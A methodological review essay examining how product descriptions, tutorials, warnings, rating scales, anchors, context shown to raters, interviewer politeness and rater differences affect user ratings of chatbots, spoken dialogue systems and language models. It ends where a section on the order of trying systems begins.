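It is unclear whether participants took the first survey before or after seeing the web page. According to the summary of the experiment, they saw the page first, and the results section treats the differences in the table as effects of the page. But the description of the procedure puts the survey first, in which case the differences between the groups would be due to chance. A chance difference as large as the one in perceived intelligence would occur only about once in a thousand experiments, so the survey probably came after the page. The order matters because Morabito and colleagues use this survey as the baseline for everything they say about how impressions changed.

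After the three tasks, the undersold group's ratings had risen, the oversold group's had fallen, and the matched group's had fallen slightly. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap between the oversold and undersold groups narrowed but did not close. However, they do not report a test of the gap after use in either the article or its appendix. If the ratings varied as much after use as before, the gap in usefulness would stop being significant once it had shrunk by about a tenth, and the gap in intelligence once it had shrunk by about two fifths. The remaining gap could therefore be due to chance.

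Morabito and colleagues report that the more the page oversold a model, the more its ratings fell, even after they adjusted for the model's actual level. This does not show that the page's effect lasted. If the page raised the first rating but did not affect the second, the ratings of oversold models would still fall further, because they started higher.

The groups also used different models, because the best model in a family could not be oversold and the worst could not be undersold. Two thirds of the oversold group used one of the weakest models and none used the strongest, while two thirds of the undersold group used one of the strongest. If the oversold group still gave higher ratings after use, it did so despite having worse models, so the effect of the page may be larger than the gap in ratings. But the difference in model quality may also explain some of the narrowing. The cleanest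 comparison would include only GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which appear in all three conditions with 18 people in each, but Morabito and colleagues do not report this comparison for the ratings.

The page had no significant effect on the quality of participants' work, which GPT-5 scored from 1 to 5 on several criteria. Each step up in the model's actual level raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations (p = .0006). Each step up in the description, from undersold to matched or from matched to oversold, raised it by 0.14 (p = .276). From these figures, the true effect of a step in the description could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.4, so the experiment cannot rule out a moderate effect.

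The scores are also rough. Three people rated a sample of the submissions, and the average correlation between their rankings was only 0.30. GPT-5's scores agreed with theirs about as well as they agreed with each other. Its agreement with them was much higher on the pictures (0.58) than on the job messages (0.17) or the funny phrases (0.16), yet better models scored significantly higher only on the messages and phrases. Agreement was also lower for work done with OpenAI's models than for work done with Anthropic's.

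Participants did behave differently in the letter task. The oversold group sent more and shorter messages, and the phrases they submitted were closer to the model's own wording. The undersold group wrote longer messages and more often built on the model's suggestions. Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to participants' expectations. But the oversold group had more of the weak models, which may have made people ask again more often. The letter task also always came last, so the difference may depend on the type of task or on how long people had been using the model.

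### What predicted a change of impression

Morabito and colleagues tested three possible predictors of how much a person's impression of the model changed. The first column is for usefulness and ease of use. Each figure is the number of standard deviations by which the change in impression rose when the predictor rose by one.

| Predictor | Usefulness and ease of use | Perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
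| Quality of the participant's work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in confidence in doing the tasks with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

All the figures except those for quality were significant. Morabito and colleagues conclude that impressions change because of the experience of using a model, not because of its output. They also say that users' evaluations measure how expectations are managed at least as much as they measure the model.

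The figures do not establish that expectations influenced the final rating. Participants said after each task whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. As with the online game in the previous section, a good session could raise both these answers and the final rating, even if expectations had no influence. Morabito and colleagues reply that the questions used different scales and came at different times, and that the confidence question was about the participant, not the model. These differences make it less likely that the answers merely repeat each other, but they do not rule out a common cause.

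The quality scores have the opposite problem, because noise in a measure makes its relation to anything else look weaker than it is. Human raters could barely agree on which submissions were good, so a coefficient near zero does not show that users ignored quality. Users may also have judged quality by things the scoring left out, such as how much effort the model saved them. Supporting the claim about expectation management would require comparing how much the description and the actual model each changed ratings after use, and the three predictors do not provide that comparison.

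### Why the travel assistant and the language models gave different results

In the travel experiment, people who had expected less gave better ratings after use. In the language-model experiment, the oversold group still seems to have given higher ratings after use, though by a smaller margin than before. These results may conflict less than they appear to, because only Khadpe and colleagues tested the difference after use. If the remaining gap between the language-model groups was due to chance, the travel experiment would have found a contrast effect and the language-model experiment no lasting effect.

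If overselling did have a lasting advantage, the size of the mismatch between description and system could be one reason. The travel assistant was a human professional behind a screen, so "toddler" was a very large mismatch. Calling GPT-4 "GPT-5" is a smaller one. Assimilation-contrast theory would predict contrast for the toddler and assimilation for the renamed GPT-4. The second travel experiment fits this fairly well, since the toddler was the only description that clearly stood out. But some participants in the language-model study read about a model two levels above the one they used, and Morabito and colleagues do not report whether the effect after use changed direction for them.

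The direction of the mismatch also differed. The travel assistant exceeded both groups' expectations, while many people in the oversold group used a model that was worse than its description. This makes the results harder to reconcile. If disappointments affect ratings more than pleasant surprises do, as prospect theory suggests, the contrast effect should have been stronger among the oversold participants.

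The kind of description may matter more than either. People know that a travel bot isn't a toddler, so they may use the toddler as a standard of comparison and be impressed when the bot can find a flight. A page with a model's name and scores appears to give facts about the model itself, and people may use those facts to interpret an ambiguous answer. In Bless and Schwarz's account, information used as a standard of comparison produces contrast, while information used to interpret the thing being judged produces assimilation. The statement that a mental-health chatbot has empathy also describes the system itself, and it too was followed by higher ratings. Jokinen's results fit this account if the words "speech interface" made people compare the system with a human speaker, although her groups were too small to give it much support.

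Participants in the two experiments also answered some different questions. Perceived intelligence is close to what the web page described, and participants who are unsure how intelligent a model is can reasonably consider its name. Intention to adopt depends more on whether they liked the service. But participants in both experiments also answered questions about ease of use and usefulness in some form, so the choice of questions can explain only part of the difference. Neither experiment relied on a simple rating of overall satisfaction.

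Length of use probably does not explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. The travel conversations lasted up to about 20 minutes, and the language-model participants had to spend at least 15 minutes on their tasks. If anything, the questions the researchers asked should have produced the opposite results. Khadpe and colleagues deliberately avoided asking whether the assistant had met expectations, because the question could draw attention to the contrast between expectation and experience, whereas Morabito and colleagues asked it after every task.

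Their advice to companies is more consistent with a contrast effect than with a lasting benefit from overselling. They warn that overselling a tool to employees risks lowering their satisfaction later, and that an honestly marketed model is more likely to exceed users' expectations. Their data give some support to the second point. In the letter task, the undersold group was the most likely to say that the model had done better than expected, with an average of 2.37 on a three-point scale, against 2.06 for the oversold group. But the undersold group also had better models. And in the linear model, if assimilation is strong enough, a user who expected little can be pleasantly surprised and still give a lower rating than one who expected a lot.

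An experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same language model and varying both how good the description makes it sound and whether the description uses a metaphor or facts. If the kind of description matters, a toddler metaphor should raise ratings after use and a page of low scores should lower them. If the size of the gap between the description and the model's actual quality matters, both descriptions should lower ratings when they slightly understate the model and raise them when they greatly understate it.

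## Do instructions and warnings improve the dialogue or only the score?

The experiments in the previous section changed what users believed about a system, but instructions can also change how they use it. Suppose a telephone email system cannot interpret "Could you see whether Kim ever got back to me?" but accepts "Read me my messages from Kim". A caller who has learned the second phrasing from a tutorial uses it, hears the message and rates the system higher because the call went better. If the instructions only warn her that the system often mishears people, she may ask the first question, run into the error and still give a higher rating than she would have without the warning, because she expected the error.

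Many instructions improve the dialogue and also raise the score by lowering users' standards. Callers who read a list of commands learn what to say, but they also learn that the system understands little else. If they give a higher rating, it could therefore come from better calls, lower standards or both.

### Telling better calls from lower standards

To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator needs records of the calls as well as the ratings. If callers who received instructions complete more tasks, have fewer recognition errors and finish sooner, the instructions improved the dialogue. If none of this changes but the ratings rise, the instructions probably changed the standard callers used to judge the dialogue. In that case, callers who received instructions should also report lower expectations when asked just before the call.

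Some of these measures are easy to misread. A short call may mean that the call went smoothly or that the caller gave up, so duration is informative only alongside task success. The system's log shows which utterances it rejected, but not which ones it accepted but misrecognized, so somebody has to listen to the calls to count all the errors. People who expect little of the system may speak more clearly, so a drop in errors shows that the dialogue improved but doesn't rule out an effect of callers' expectations.

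Listeners like the trained students in Ultes and colleagues' study can provide another check, as long as they don't know which callers received instructions. If instructed callers rate their own dialogues higher than uninstructed callers do, but the listeners rate the instructed callers' dialogues no higher than the others, the difference is probably in the callers' standards.

A tutorial can also count twice in a questionnaire's total. On the ELVIS form, it could raise the scores for knowing what to say and for the system working as expected, even if the system recognised speech no better than before. Knowing what to say is a real benefit, but an evaluator who sees only the total can't distinguish it from better speech recognition.

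### What a short tutorial teaches

Tutorials made sense for early spoken systems because these systems accepted only a small part of what people might say. When callers said anything else, the systems rejected or misunderstood them, calls grew longer and fewer callers achieved what they wanted. Kamm, Litman and Walker (1998), in *From novice to expert*, gave people a short tutorial before they used a spoken email system. The tutorial efficiently taught users what they could do and improved their perception of the system. Because users could do more after the tutorial, there is reason to think their better perception was at least partly deserved.

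Such an advantage may not last long, because people also learn by using a system. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011) cites the tutorial paper as evidence that novices perform about as well as experts after two tasks. If so, a tutorial can save callers trouble in their first two tasks but helps little afterwards. Averaging ratings over many tasks could then hide most of its benefit, and testing only first calls could exaggerate its value for regular users.

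The same work applied this finding to NJFun, a telephone system that suggested things to do in New Jersey and learned its policy from calls. Each caller did six tasks, and the researchers counted the first two as novice dialogues and the last four as expert dialogues. In the expert dialogues, callers completed 46% of tasks while the system was gathering training data and 69% with the learned policy (p < .001). The researchers suspected that the policy suited experienced callers slightly better because most of its training calls came from them, and suggested retraining it if most users would be novices.

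If that is right, teaching callers also changes which policy works best. A developer who trains a system only with people who have taken a tutorial may end up with a policy that works badly for people who haven't. But callers seem to have done the six tasks in the same order, so the expert dialogues also involved different tasks from the novice ones. Some of the apparent effect of expertise may therefore come from the tasks.

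### An assistant that was right half the time

The most detailed experiment on preparing users for mistakes, reported in Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett's *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (2019), tested a Scheduling Assistant rather than a dialogue system. In an imitation of the Outlook email program, the assistant highlighted sentences it took to be meeting requests, and users could click on a highlight to put the meeting in their calendar. Other people had written the emails, so higher ratings could not have come from users learning to phrase things in a way the assistant understood.

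In a pretest, people expected the assistant to be right about 75% of the time. The researchers set its accuracy to 50% so that it would disappoint most of them, and designed three ways to prepare users:

- An *accuracy indicator* showed a half-filled gauge, the figure 50% and a sentence explaining it.
- An *example-based explanation* showed four sentences with the assistant's decision about each, including one apparent mistake.
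- A *control slider* offered a choice between fewer highlights, with some requests missed, and more highlights, with some false alarms.

The first study tested whether these designs changed what people expected. Of the 150 participants, 116 passed an attention check. People who saw the indicator lowered their average estimate of the assistant's accuracy from 77% to 68%, which was still well above the 50% they had read. People who did not see it raised their estimate from 74% to 79%. The difference between the two groups' final estimates was statistically significant (p < .01). Everyone in the group without the indicator had seen the examples, so explaining how a system works may make people expect more of it.

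In the second study, participants used the assistant to deal with 20 emails. The analysis included 325 people. About half used a version that rarely missed a request but raised many false alarms, and the rest used one that raised few false alarms but missed many requests. Both versions classified 10 of the 20 emails correctly.

| | Few misses | Few false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Requests correctly highlighted | 5 | 5 |
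| Other emails correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Missed requests | 2 | 8 |
| Accuracy as users saw it | 70.9% | 57.5% |
| Acceptance (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

The acceptance measure combined answers about future use, recommending the assistant, helpfulness, productivity and annoyance. Both differences were significant (p < .001) and contradicted the researchers' prediction that false alarms would bother people more than misses. The researchers suggest that users can ignore a false highlight, but after a miss they have to find the request themselves and enter the meeting by hand.

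However, the two versions differed in more than the type of error. Judging by the counts, one group had 7 meeting requests to deal with and the other had 13, so the second group had more scheduling to do and less help with it. Users may also have taken the accuracy question to mean the share of requests that the assistant found, because its scale ran from "never correctly detects meetings" to "always correctly detects meetings". The assistant found 5 of 7 requests (71%) in one version and 5 of 13 (38%) in the other. If users did read the question that way, those with the first version rated its accuracy almost exactly right, and those with the second rated it too high.

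The three designs had no significant effect on ratings of the version with few misses, which roughly met people's expectations. With the other version, people who had seen one of the designs accepted the assistant more than people who had seen none (5.23 against 4.56, p < .05) and reported more satisfaction (4.43 against 3.86). Kocielnik and colleagues call the satisfaction difference significant (p = 0.05), but the test they report doesn't fit groups of this size. If the groups were the same 58 and 23 people as for acceptance, the published averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.19. The evidence for a benefit is therefore mainly the difference in acceptance.

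Prepared and unprepared users did not differ significantly in how accurately they handled the emails or how long they took (4.85 versus 5.38 minutes). This is consistent with preparation changing users' standards but not their work, although the study could have missed a small improvement. Participants looked at the designs for only about 15 seconds on average.

It is less clear that lower expectations were responsible. Compared with no preparation, the slider had the clearest benefit, while the accuracy indicator had only a marginal one (p < .1). In the first study, the slider had made people feel more in control, and the indicator slightly less. People who believe they chose the balance of errors may blame the assistant less for them. But the researchers had already assigned each person to one version, so the slider apparently didn't affect the highlights. Kocielnik and colleagues present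 their designs as an alternative to the deception that marketing studies use to set expectations, but that description fits the indicator better than the slider.

### Warning users before a chatbot fails

Customer service is a closer test, because users are in conversation and some are angry before it begins. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues analysed data from an international telecommunications company and ran four experiments. When customers started out angry, giving the chatbot human features such as a name and a face lowered their satisfaction and their opinion of the company.

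*When humanlike chatbots miss the mark in customer service interactions* (2021), a news release about the research, describes an experiment with 192 people. Participants expected more of a humanlike chatbot, and their intention to buy fell when it did not meet those expectations. In another experiment, explicitly lowering expectations before the chat reduced angry customers' negative response. The chatbot's human features raised the standard customers judged it by, and the warning lowered that standard again, which is a contrast effect. A modest opening message might also calm an angry customer for other reasons, such as sounding like an apology.

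Expectations mattered most when the service failed. When the chatbot did not resolve the problem, participants thought less of the company if the chatbot was humanlike. When it did, the two types of chatbot got equally good evaluations. Similarly, preparing people for the Scheduling Assistant helped only with the version that disappointed them. In the travel experiment described earlier, however, an assistant that did well got better ratings when it was described as a toddler.

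Other warnings give customers information they can act on. QUT (2022), an Australian university, reports research by Paula Dootson and her co-authors on how customers react when a chatbot fails. Customers were less likely to become aggressive if they knew early on that a human could intervene. Customers who know this may find a failure less frustrating, but they also know how they might still get help. To see whether the warning improved the service, an evaluator would need to count how many problems were solved in the end, including those staff solved.

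Weiler, Matt and Hess (2021) treat such messages as a form of inoculation, in which telling users about likely failures beforehand should prepare them for those failures. They reason that a system that learns from its users may be unable to avoid failures at first, because it needs data from each user to support that user well. Yet people often stop using a conversational agent as soon as it fails, so a later success cannot make up for the failure. If a warning persuades them to try again and the next attempt works, the warning has improved the dialogue without teaching them any commands.

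If a warning keeps users from leaving after an error, the average rating might even go down. Suppose 100 people start a chat without a warning. After the first error, 40 leave without giving a rating, and the other 60 give an average of 4. With a warning, all 100 stay. The 60 still give an average of 4, and the 40 who would have left get a slow but usable answer and give it a 3. The average drops to 3.6, although more people got help. A comparison of warned and unwarned users therefore has to count everyone who started a chat, not just those who reached the questionnaire.

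### Accurate warnings and understatements

A warning can be useful even if it changes neither the dialogue nor the rating, because it may help users decide when to rely on the system. Suppose an assistant enters meetings in a calendar and gets 95 out of 100 right. Checking an entry takes one minute, and an unnoticed mistake wastes ten. A user who trusts the assistant loses about 50 minutes per 100 meetings, and one who checks every entry loses 100. If the assistant truthfully reports a 5% error rate, the user can see that checking would take more time than it saves. If it claims a 30% error rate, she will expect to lose 300 minutes by trusting it, so she will check every entry and waste 50 minutes. She may still be pleasantly surprised by how few mistakes she finds.

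The linear model shows why ratings alone do not reveal whether a warning has made them more accurate. Suppose the quality of a service is worth 4 points, and each point of expectation above that lowers the rating by 0.35, while each point below raises it by the same amount. A user who expects 5 then gives 3.65. An accurate warning lowers her expectation to 4, and she gives 4, which matches the quality. A warning that understates the quality and lowers her expectation to 3 raises her rating to 4.35. Since each step raises the rating by 0.35, a developer who looks only at ratings cannot tell that the first removed an error and the second introduced one. For users who assimilate, the accurate warning would lower the rating but still make it more accurate.

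An evaluator can tell an accurate warning from an understatement by comparing the system's claimed ability with its measured ability. Suppose an email system tells users that it understands about seven requests in ten. The warning is accurate if a sample of calls shows a rate near seven in ten, and an understatement if the rate is nine in ten. This comparison doesn't use the users' ratings, so a pleasant surprise can't influence it.

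Vague, modest descriptions of a chatbot are harder to check for accuracy. The American Marketing Association's summary of the same name (2021) suggests that companies could downplay what humanlike chatbots can do, citing Slack's chatbot, which introduced itself as a simple bot "with only a few tricks up my metaphorical sleeve". That description is fair for a bot that can do only a few things, but it would understate what a capable language model can do. A standing notice that an assistant can make mistakes is true of every assistant, so it hardly helps users decide which answers to check.

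A precise figure can be accurate by one measure and wrong by another. The Scheduling Assistant's 50% was its share of correct decisions over all emails, but the indicator presented it as the percentage of correct meeting detections. One version of the assistant found 71% of the meeting requests, and 38% of its highlights were right. In the other version, these figures were reversed. A user deciding whether to search the remaining emails for missed requests would have needed to know the share of requests found. A warning should therefore state the measure the user needs for their decision, and an evaluator should test the warning against that measure.

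A system's ability also depends on who is using it. If it understands nine in ten requests from callers who have taken a tutorial and six in ten from other callers, an announcement of "nine in ten" is accurate only for the first group.

An evaluator can give users the system's true accuracy rather than deliberately understate it, ask what they now expect, and reword the explanation if their answers are still far from that figure. People who read that the Scheduling Assistant was 50% accurate still expected 68%, so a lower figure might have given them a more accurate expectation. But understating the accuracy would mislead anyone who took the number literally, and the right amount of understatement would differ from user to user.

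## How much do the questionnaire and the person asking matter?

In the experiments on descriptions, instructions and warnings, evaluators changed what users knew about a system. They can also change its score by collecting the ratings differently, such as with a different scale, a number printed on the form or a different interviewer.

These effects depend partly on who is rating. Users rate a conversation they had themselves, while *outside readers*, often crowd workers hired online, rate the system's replies from a transcript. Most experiments on rating scales used outside readers, who needed nothing from the conversation, never had to repeat themselves to the system, and knew only what the evaluator showed them. An effect found with outside readers may therefore be larger, smaller or absent in users' ratings.

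### Scales and anchors

Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, compared four rating methods. The replies came from three chatbots that had learned from conversations on Reddit, a discussion website. Crowd workers judged the replies in 50 conversations for readability (how easy a reply is to understand) and coherence (how well it fits the conversation). A separate group of 40 workers used each method:

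- On a *Likert scale*, workers chose a number from 1 to 6.
- With a *fixed reference*, they saw a reply written by a person, with a value of 100, and gave each chatbot's reply a number from 0 to 999 relative to it.
- With a *computed reference*, they did the same, but a formula set the value of the human reply for each conversation.
- With *ranking*, they put the three replies in order from best to worst.

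The table shows how similar the workers' ratings were, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Agreement is lower when some workers rate more generously than others, but consistency is not affected.

| | Likert | Fixed reference | Computed reference | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, consistency | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Readability, agreement | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Coherence, consistency | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
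| Coherence, agreement | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

When workers rated readability on the Likert scale, their scores showed much lower agreement than consistency. They ordered the replies in similar ways, but some gave higher scores throughout. Ranking removes this difference because every worker has to assign the same set of ranks, but it doesn't show whether all three replies were bad.

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous scales, on which workers can give any number in a range, are more reliable than Likert scales or ranking. But both of their continuous methods came with a reference reply, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the scale and how much from the reference. They also converted these scores to a logarithmic scale before the comparison, which may have made them look more reliable. The 0.95 is doubtful too, because they mark it as not statistically significant,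 which is strange for such a high value from 40 people.

Workers can also agree for the wrong reasons. On the Likert scale, scores for readability and coherence were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.1), but with the two kinds of reference the correlations were 0.79 and 0.77. Perhaps workers chose one number by comparing with the reference and then gave both qualities similar scores. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect *anchoring*, the tendency to rely too heavily on one piece of information, such as the number 100.

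They tested this the following year. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, had 77 crowd workers rate similar replies by *magnitude estimation*, in which raters may use any number they like and, in principle, give a reply that is twice as good a number twice as high. Workers in the anchor groups saw a human reply with a value of 100, while the others saw neither the reply nor the number. Some workers answered the questions about readability and coherence on one screen and others on two. The researchers assigned them at random. These were the average ratings:

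| | No anchor | Anchor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 58.92 | 72.94 |
| One question per screen | 61.25 | 69.02 |

The anchor raised the average by 14 points when both questions were on one screen, with readability rising from 65 to 83 and coherence from 53 to 63. It raised the average by 8 points in the other layout. Santhanam and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the number or the human reply caused the effect.

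The higher averages may not mean that workers thought better of the replies. The anchor sets what 100 means for every worker. Without it, one worker may mark out of 50 and another out of 100, and the first will give lower numbers for the same opinion.

The results for fast and slow workers fit this explanation. Among the 50 people who finished faster than average, the anchor raised ratings by only about 2 points in either layout. Among the 27 slower ones, it raised them by 33 points with both questions on one screen and 24 points with one per screen. Two of the paper's tables give different sizes for these groups, and only the sizes used here reproduce the overall averages. Only seven slow workers saw both questions on one screen without an anchor, and their ratings averaged about 40, so a few people who preferred small numbers could have produced most of the effect in that layout.

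Putting the questions on separate screens reduced the effect of the anchor, but when there was no anchor, it lowered consistency on coherence from 0.76 to 0.15. Workers may find it hard to rate coherence on its own, and use their readability score as a reference when they can see it.

Ordinary satisfaction forms rarely include a reference reply, but they can contain less obvious anchors. In the bus information study by Ultes and colleagues, for example, every dialogue started with a score of 5. A caller who lowers the score step by step from 5 may give a higher final score than one who starts from an empty form.

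### What an outside reader sees

A user who asks for a film knows what she asked for earlier and which films she has already watched, but an outside reader may not. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, tested how much this missing context affects crowd workers' judgements. They took 40 replies from a collection of conversations in which one person recommended films to another, so the "system" was a person. Workers saw none, part or all of the earlier conversation. Three workers judged whether each reply was relevant to the request, and three judged whether it was very, somewhat or not useful. Those judging usefulness also saw the user's next message.

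Siro and colleagues found that workers who saw no earlier messages gave the most favourable labels and tended to assume the reply was good. For example, if a user asks for "another one like that", a worker who doesn't know which film she means has no reason to mark the recommendation down.

With more context, workers agreed more about relevance but not always about usefulness. On relevance, agreement beyond chance rose from 0.53 with no context to 0.70 with the full conversation. On usefulness, it was 0.64 with no context, 0.68 with some and 0.56 with the full conversation. The full conversation sometimes contained conflicting evidence, as when the system recommended a film that the user had already seen but said she would watch.

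The usefulness labels that workers gave with no context and with full context matched for only 14.63% of replies. About a third would have matched if workers had picked among the three labels at random. So the extra context probably changed many labels systematically, though 40 replies are too few to tell how common this is elsewhere.

Agreement between workers was higher (0.75 on relevance and 0.71 on usefulness) when they saw only the reply and the user's first request than when they saw everything. But they then rated 60% of the replies as not useful, compared with 45% when they read a summary by GPT-4 instead. The original users gave no ratings, so the experiment cannot show which set of ratings was closer to their opinions.

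Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, looked at the user's next message separately. They had 84 crowd workers rate 100 replies from the same film collection on a slider from 0 to 100. Some saw only the request and the reply, and others also saw how the user responded. These were the median scores:

| | Without the user's response | With the user's response |
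|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 71 | 65 |
| Usefulness | 70 | 56 |
| Interestingness | 37 | 50 |
| Explanation quality | 25 | 22 |

The differences in average scores were significant for usefulness and interestingness but not for the other two. When workers couldn't see the user's response, they rated usefulness much as they rated relevance. Reading the response let them see when a film of the right kind was no use because the user had already watched it or disliked something else about it. It also raised the correlation between their usefulness scores and two experts' ratings of user satisfaction from 0.55 to 0.66. Some of that increase is to be expected if the experts read the user's response too.

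The slider started at 0, which the researchers considered neutral. If starting values act as anchors, this may have lowered every score, but it cannot explain the differences in the table because the starting value was the same for everyone.

Users' expectations can also affect outside readers' ratings through what the users write in response. Some workers gave high relevance scores to films that did not fit the request because the user had accepted them. A user who expected little might reply "That's great, thanks!" to a mediocre suggestion, and a reader who takes this at face value would rate the suggestion too highly. Experts who listen to whole calls, as in the bus study, could make the same mistake.

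### The person or machine asking

People tend to give kinder and less varied answers about an interviewer when he asks the questions himself than when someone else does. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, 1999) reports two studies testing whether this also happens with computers. In the first, 30 people did a task with a computer and then answered questions about its performance on the same computer, on an identical computer or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more positively than the other two groups did. With about ten people per group, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

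An assistant that ends a chat by asking for a rating is in the same position as the first computer. It talks much more like a person than a 1990s computer did, which may make users more polite to it. But people are now used to talking machines, and many give their rating by pressing a button, which may not feel like answering the assistant. The old result is a reason to test for politeness today, but we can't use it to predict the size of the effect. A developer could run the test by having the assistant ask a random half of its users for a rating and asking the rest on a separate page.

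If politeness makes answers less varied, it could make two systems harder to tell apart even if it never changed which one scored higher. Suppose it raises a bad system's rating from 2 to 3 and a good one's from 4 to 4.5. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.5, so the evaluator may need more users to detect it.

Politeness to a human interviewer may even change which product people say they prefer. For *“Yours is Better!”*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, India, about video players on mobile phones. In one experiment, 200 students and drivers of auto rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis) watched the same clip on two identical phones. The interviewer said one phone "uses my new player". The clip on that phone was preferred by 103 men, while 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference.

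In another experiment, one clip was obviously worse, with much lower resolution and half the frame rate. The interviewer either presented the worse clip as hers or claimed neither. The table shows how many drivers out of 50 preferred each clip.

| Who claimed the worse clip | Preferred the worse clip | Preferred the better clip | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| A local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
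| A foreign interviewer with a translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |

Drivers were significantly more likely to prefer the worse clip when either interviewer claimed it as their own. The difference between the two interviewers was only just significant (p = 0.049), and the 27 to 19 majority for the worse clip could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). So the experiment is strong evidence that the claim moved preferences towards the worse clip, but weak evidence that most drivers would choose it. Dell and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the foreign interviewer may come from her higher social status, the presence of a second person, or both.

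The phrase "my new player" is also a problem because it describes the player as both the interviewer's and new. Some participants may have preferred the player because they expected a new product to be better, which would be an ordinary effect of expectations. But that would not explain why drivers responded differently to the two interviewers, since both used the same script.

Many participants gave detailed reasons for preferring one clip, even when the two were identical. One student praised the frame rate and resolution of the interviewer's player. Dell and colleagues take this as a sign that people really believed the clip was better, but someone being polite could also invent reasons. Either way, an evaluator cannot rule out the bias by asking people to explain their ratings.

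Social pressure is probably weaker when people rate a dialogue system on a web page than when they rate a video player in a two-minute interview. A dialogue system evaluation is most like the interview when a researcher invites people to her laboratory, introduces a system as her own work and waits while they fill in the form. If she also introduces a competitor's system for comparison, her own starts with an advantage.

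### Who answers

People rate similar conversations differently even when they all use the same form. In *Finding Patterns in User Quality Judgements*, Wolters, Gödde and colleagues reanalysed a Wizard of Oz experiment in which 25 users each searched for restaurants five times. The simulated system made planned errors, and users rated the dialogue from 1 to 5 after every turn.

The researchers used cluster analysis, which groups people whose behaviour is similar, and found 12 positive users and 13 critical ones. When the system failed to understand an utterance, critical users gave an average rating of 2.5 and positive users 4.0. In the final questionnaire, critical users rated their overall impression 2.8 and positive users 3.5. The groups did not differ significantly in task success. Gender, experience with such systems, attitudes to technology and short-term memory did not predict which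 group a user belonged to.

There may not be two types of user, because cluster analysis can divide people into groups even if their severity varies smoothly. Two grouping methods agreed on 21 of the 25 people, and the groups only just met the researchers' standard for stability. The experiment still shows that some users are much more severe than others, for reasons that evaluators may not be able to measure in advance.

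Wolters and colleagues warn that a reward based on positive users' ratings may underestimate the harm that errors do, or even encourage errors, since these users tended to raise their ratings after an error. The averages they report support only the warning about underestimating harm. After the system failed to understand them, positive users lowered their ratings by 0.1 and critical users by 0.9. After it got a detail wrong, positive users lowered their ratings by 1.0 and critical users by 1.9.

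Personality may explain a little of the variation in ratings. *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022) studied users of an experimental conversational agent that asked for a 1-to-5 rating after each chat. The agent also offered to tell a story about a party, with questions such as whether the user would have checked on someone who looked sad. Users whose answers suggested they were more agreeable gave higher ratings (p = 0.02). But agreeableness and extraversion together explained only 4.5% of the variance, and agreeable people may also have had better conversations.

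Differences between raters distort a comparison less if the evaluator assigns users to systems at random, because the error they cause is then random and shrinks as the number of users grows. Suppose two equally good systems each get 3.5 from positive users and 2.8 from critical ones, and half of all users are positive. With 25 randomly assigned users per system, one system will usually get a few more positive users than the other, which typically creates a gap of about 0.1 points between their averages. With 2,500 users per system, the gap is typically about 0.01 points.

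If users choose which system they use, the mix of users may differ systematically between systems. Suppose 80% of the people who volunteer for a new version are positive, but only 40% of those who stay with the old one are. The new version then averages 3.36 and the old one 3.08, although they are equally good. This bias stays the same however many people take part.

The party story shows how much volunteers can differ from other users. Of the 760 people offered it, 532 accepted. Those who accepted and later rated the conversation gave it an average of 3.63, compared with 3.00 among those who declined. Some may have given higher ratings because they enjoyed the story, but people who were already enjoying the chat were probably also more likely to accept.

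Users also choose whether to rate at all. About 44% of those who accepted the story gave a rating, compared with 32% of those who declined it. Correcting for that difference lowers the overall average only slightly, from 3.48 to 3.44. But 453 people never gave a rating, and Papangelis and colleagues could not know what ratings they would have given.

### Which effects can reverse a ranking?

An effect that adds the same amount to every system's score cannot change the systems' order. If an evaluator uses one form for all systems, the choice of scale and anchor will mostly shift or stretch the scores together. These choices can mislead someone who compares scores from different studies. A reply that gets 65 on a form without an anchor may be better than one that gets 70 next to a reference of 100.

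Politeness also shifts all scores if each system asks for its own rating and users are equally polite to each. It can reverse the systems' ranking if only one asks for its own rating, if one seems more human than the other, or if the interviewer visibly has a stake in one of them.

How much of a conversation an outside reader sees can reverse a ranking, even when the procedure is the same for all systems. A system that keeps recommending the same film may look fine in short excerpts, because each recommendation fits the request. A reader who sees the whole conversation will notice the repetition, as users do, and may prefer a system whose individual suggestions are slightly worse.

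Random assignment removes the bias from an unequal mix of raters, but the ranking can still depend on who the raters are. Suppose a friendly system often misunderstands people, while a dull one rarely does. Critical users give the friendly system 2.5 and the dull one 3.5, while positive users give the friendly system 4.0 and the dull one 3.8. If half the users are critical, the dull system has the higher average, 3.65 to 3.25. If only a tenth are, the friendly system does, 3.85 to 3.77. Both results are correct for the people who took part, so finding out which system is better for the public requires raters who resemble the public.

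## Does the order in which systems are tried change their scores?

Having every user try every system avoids unequal groups of raters. But each user must then try one system first, and what they learn, feel or remember from it may affect how they rate the next.

### How one system affects the rating of the next

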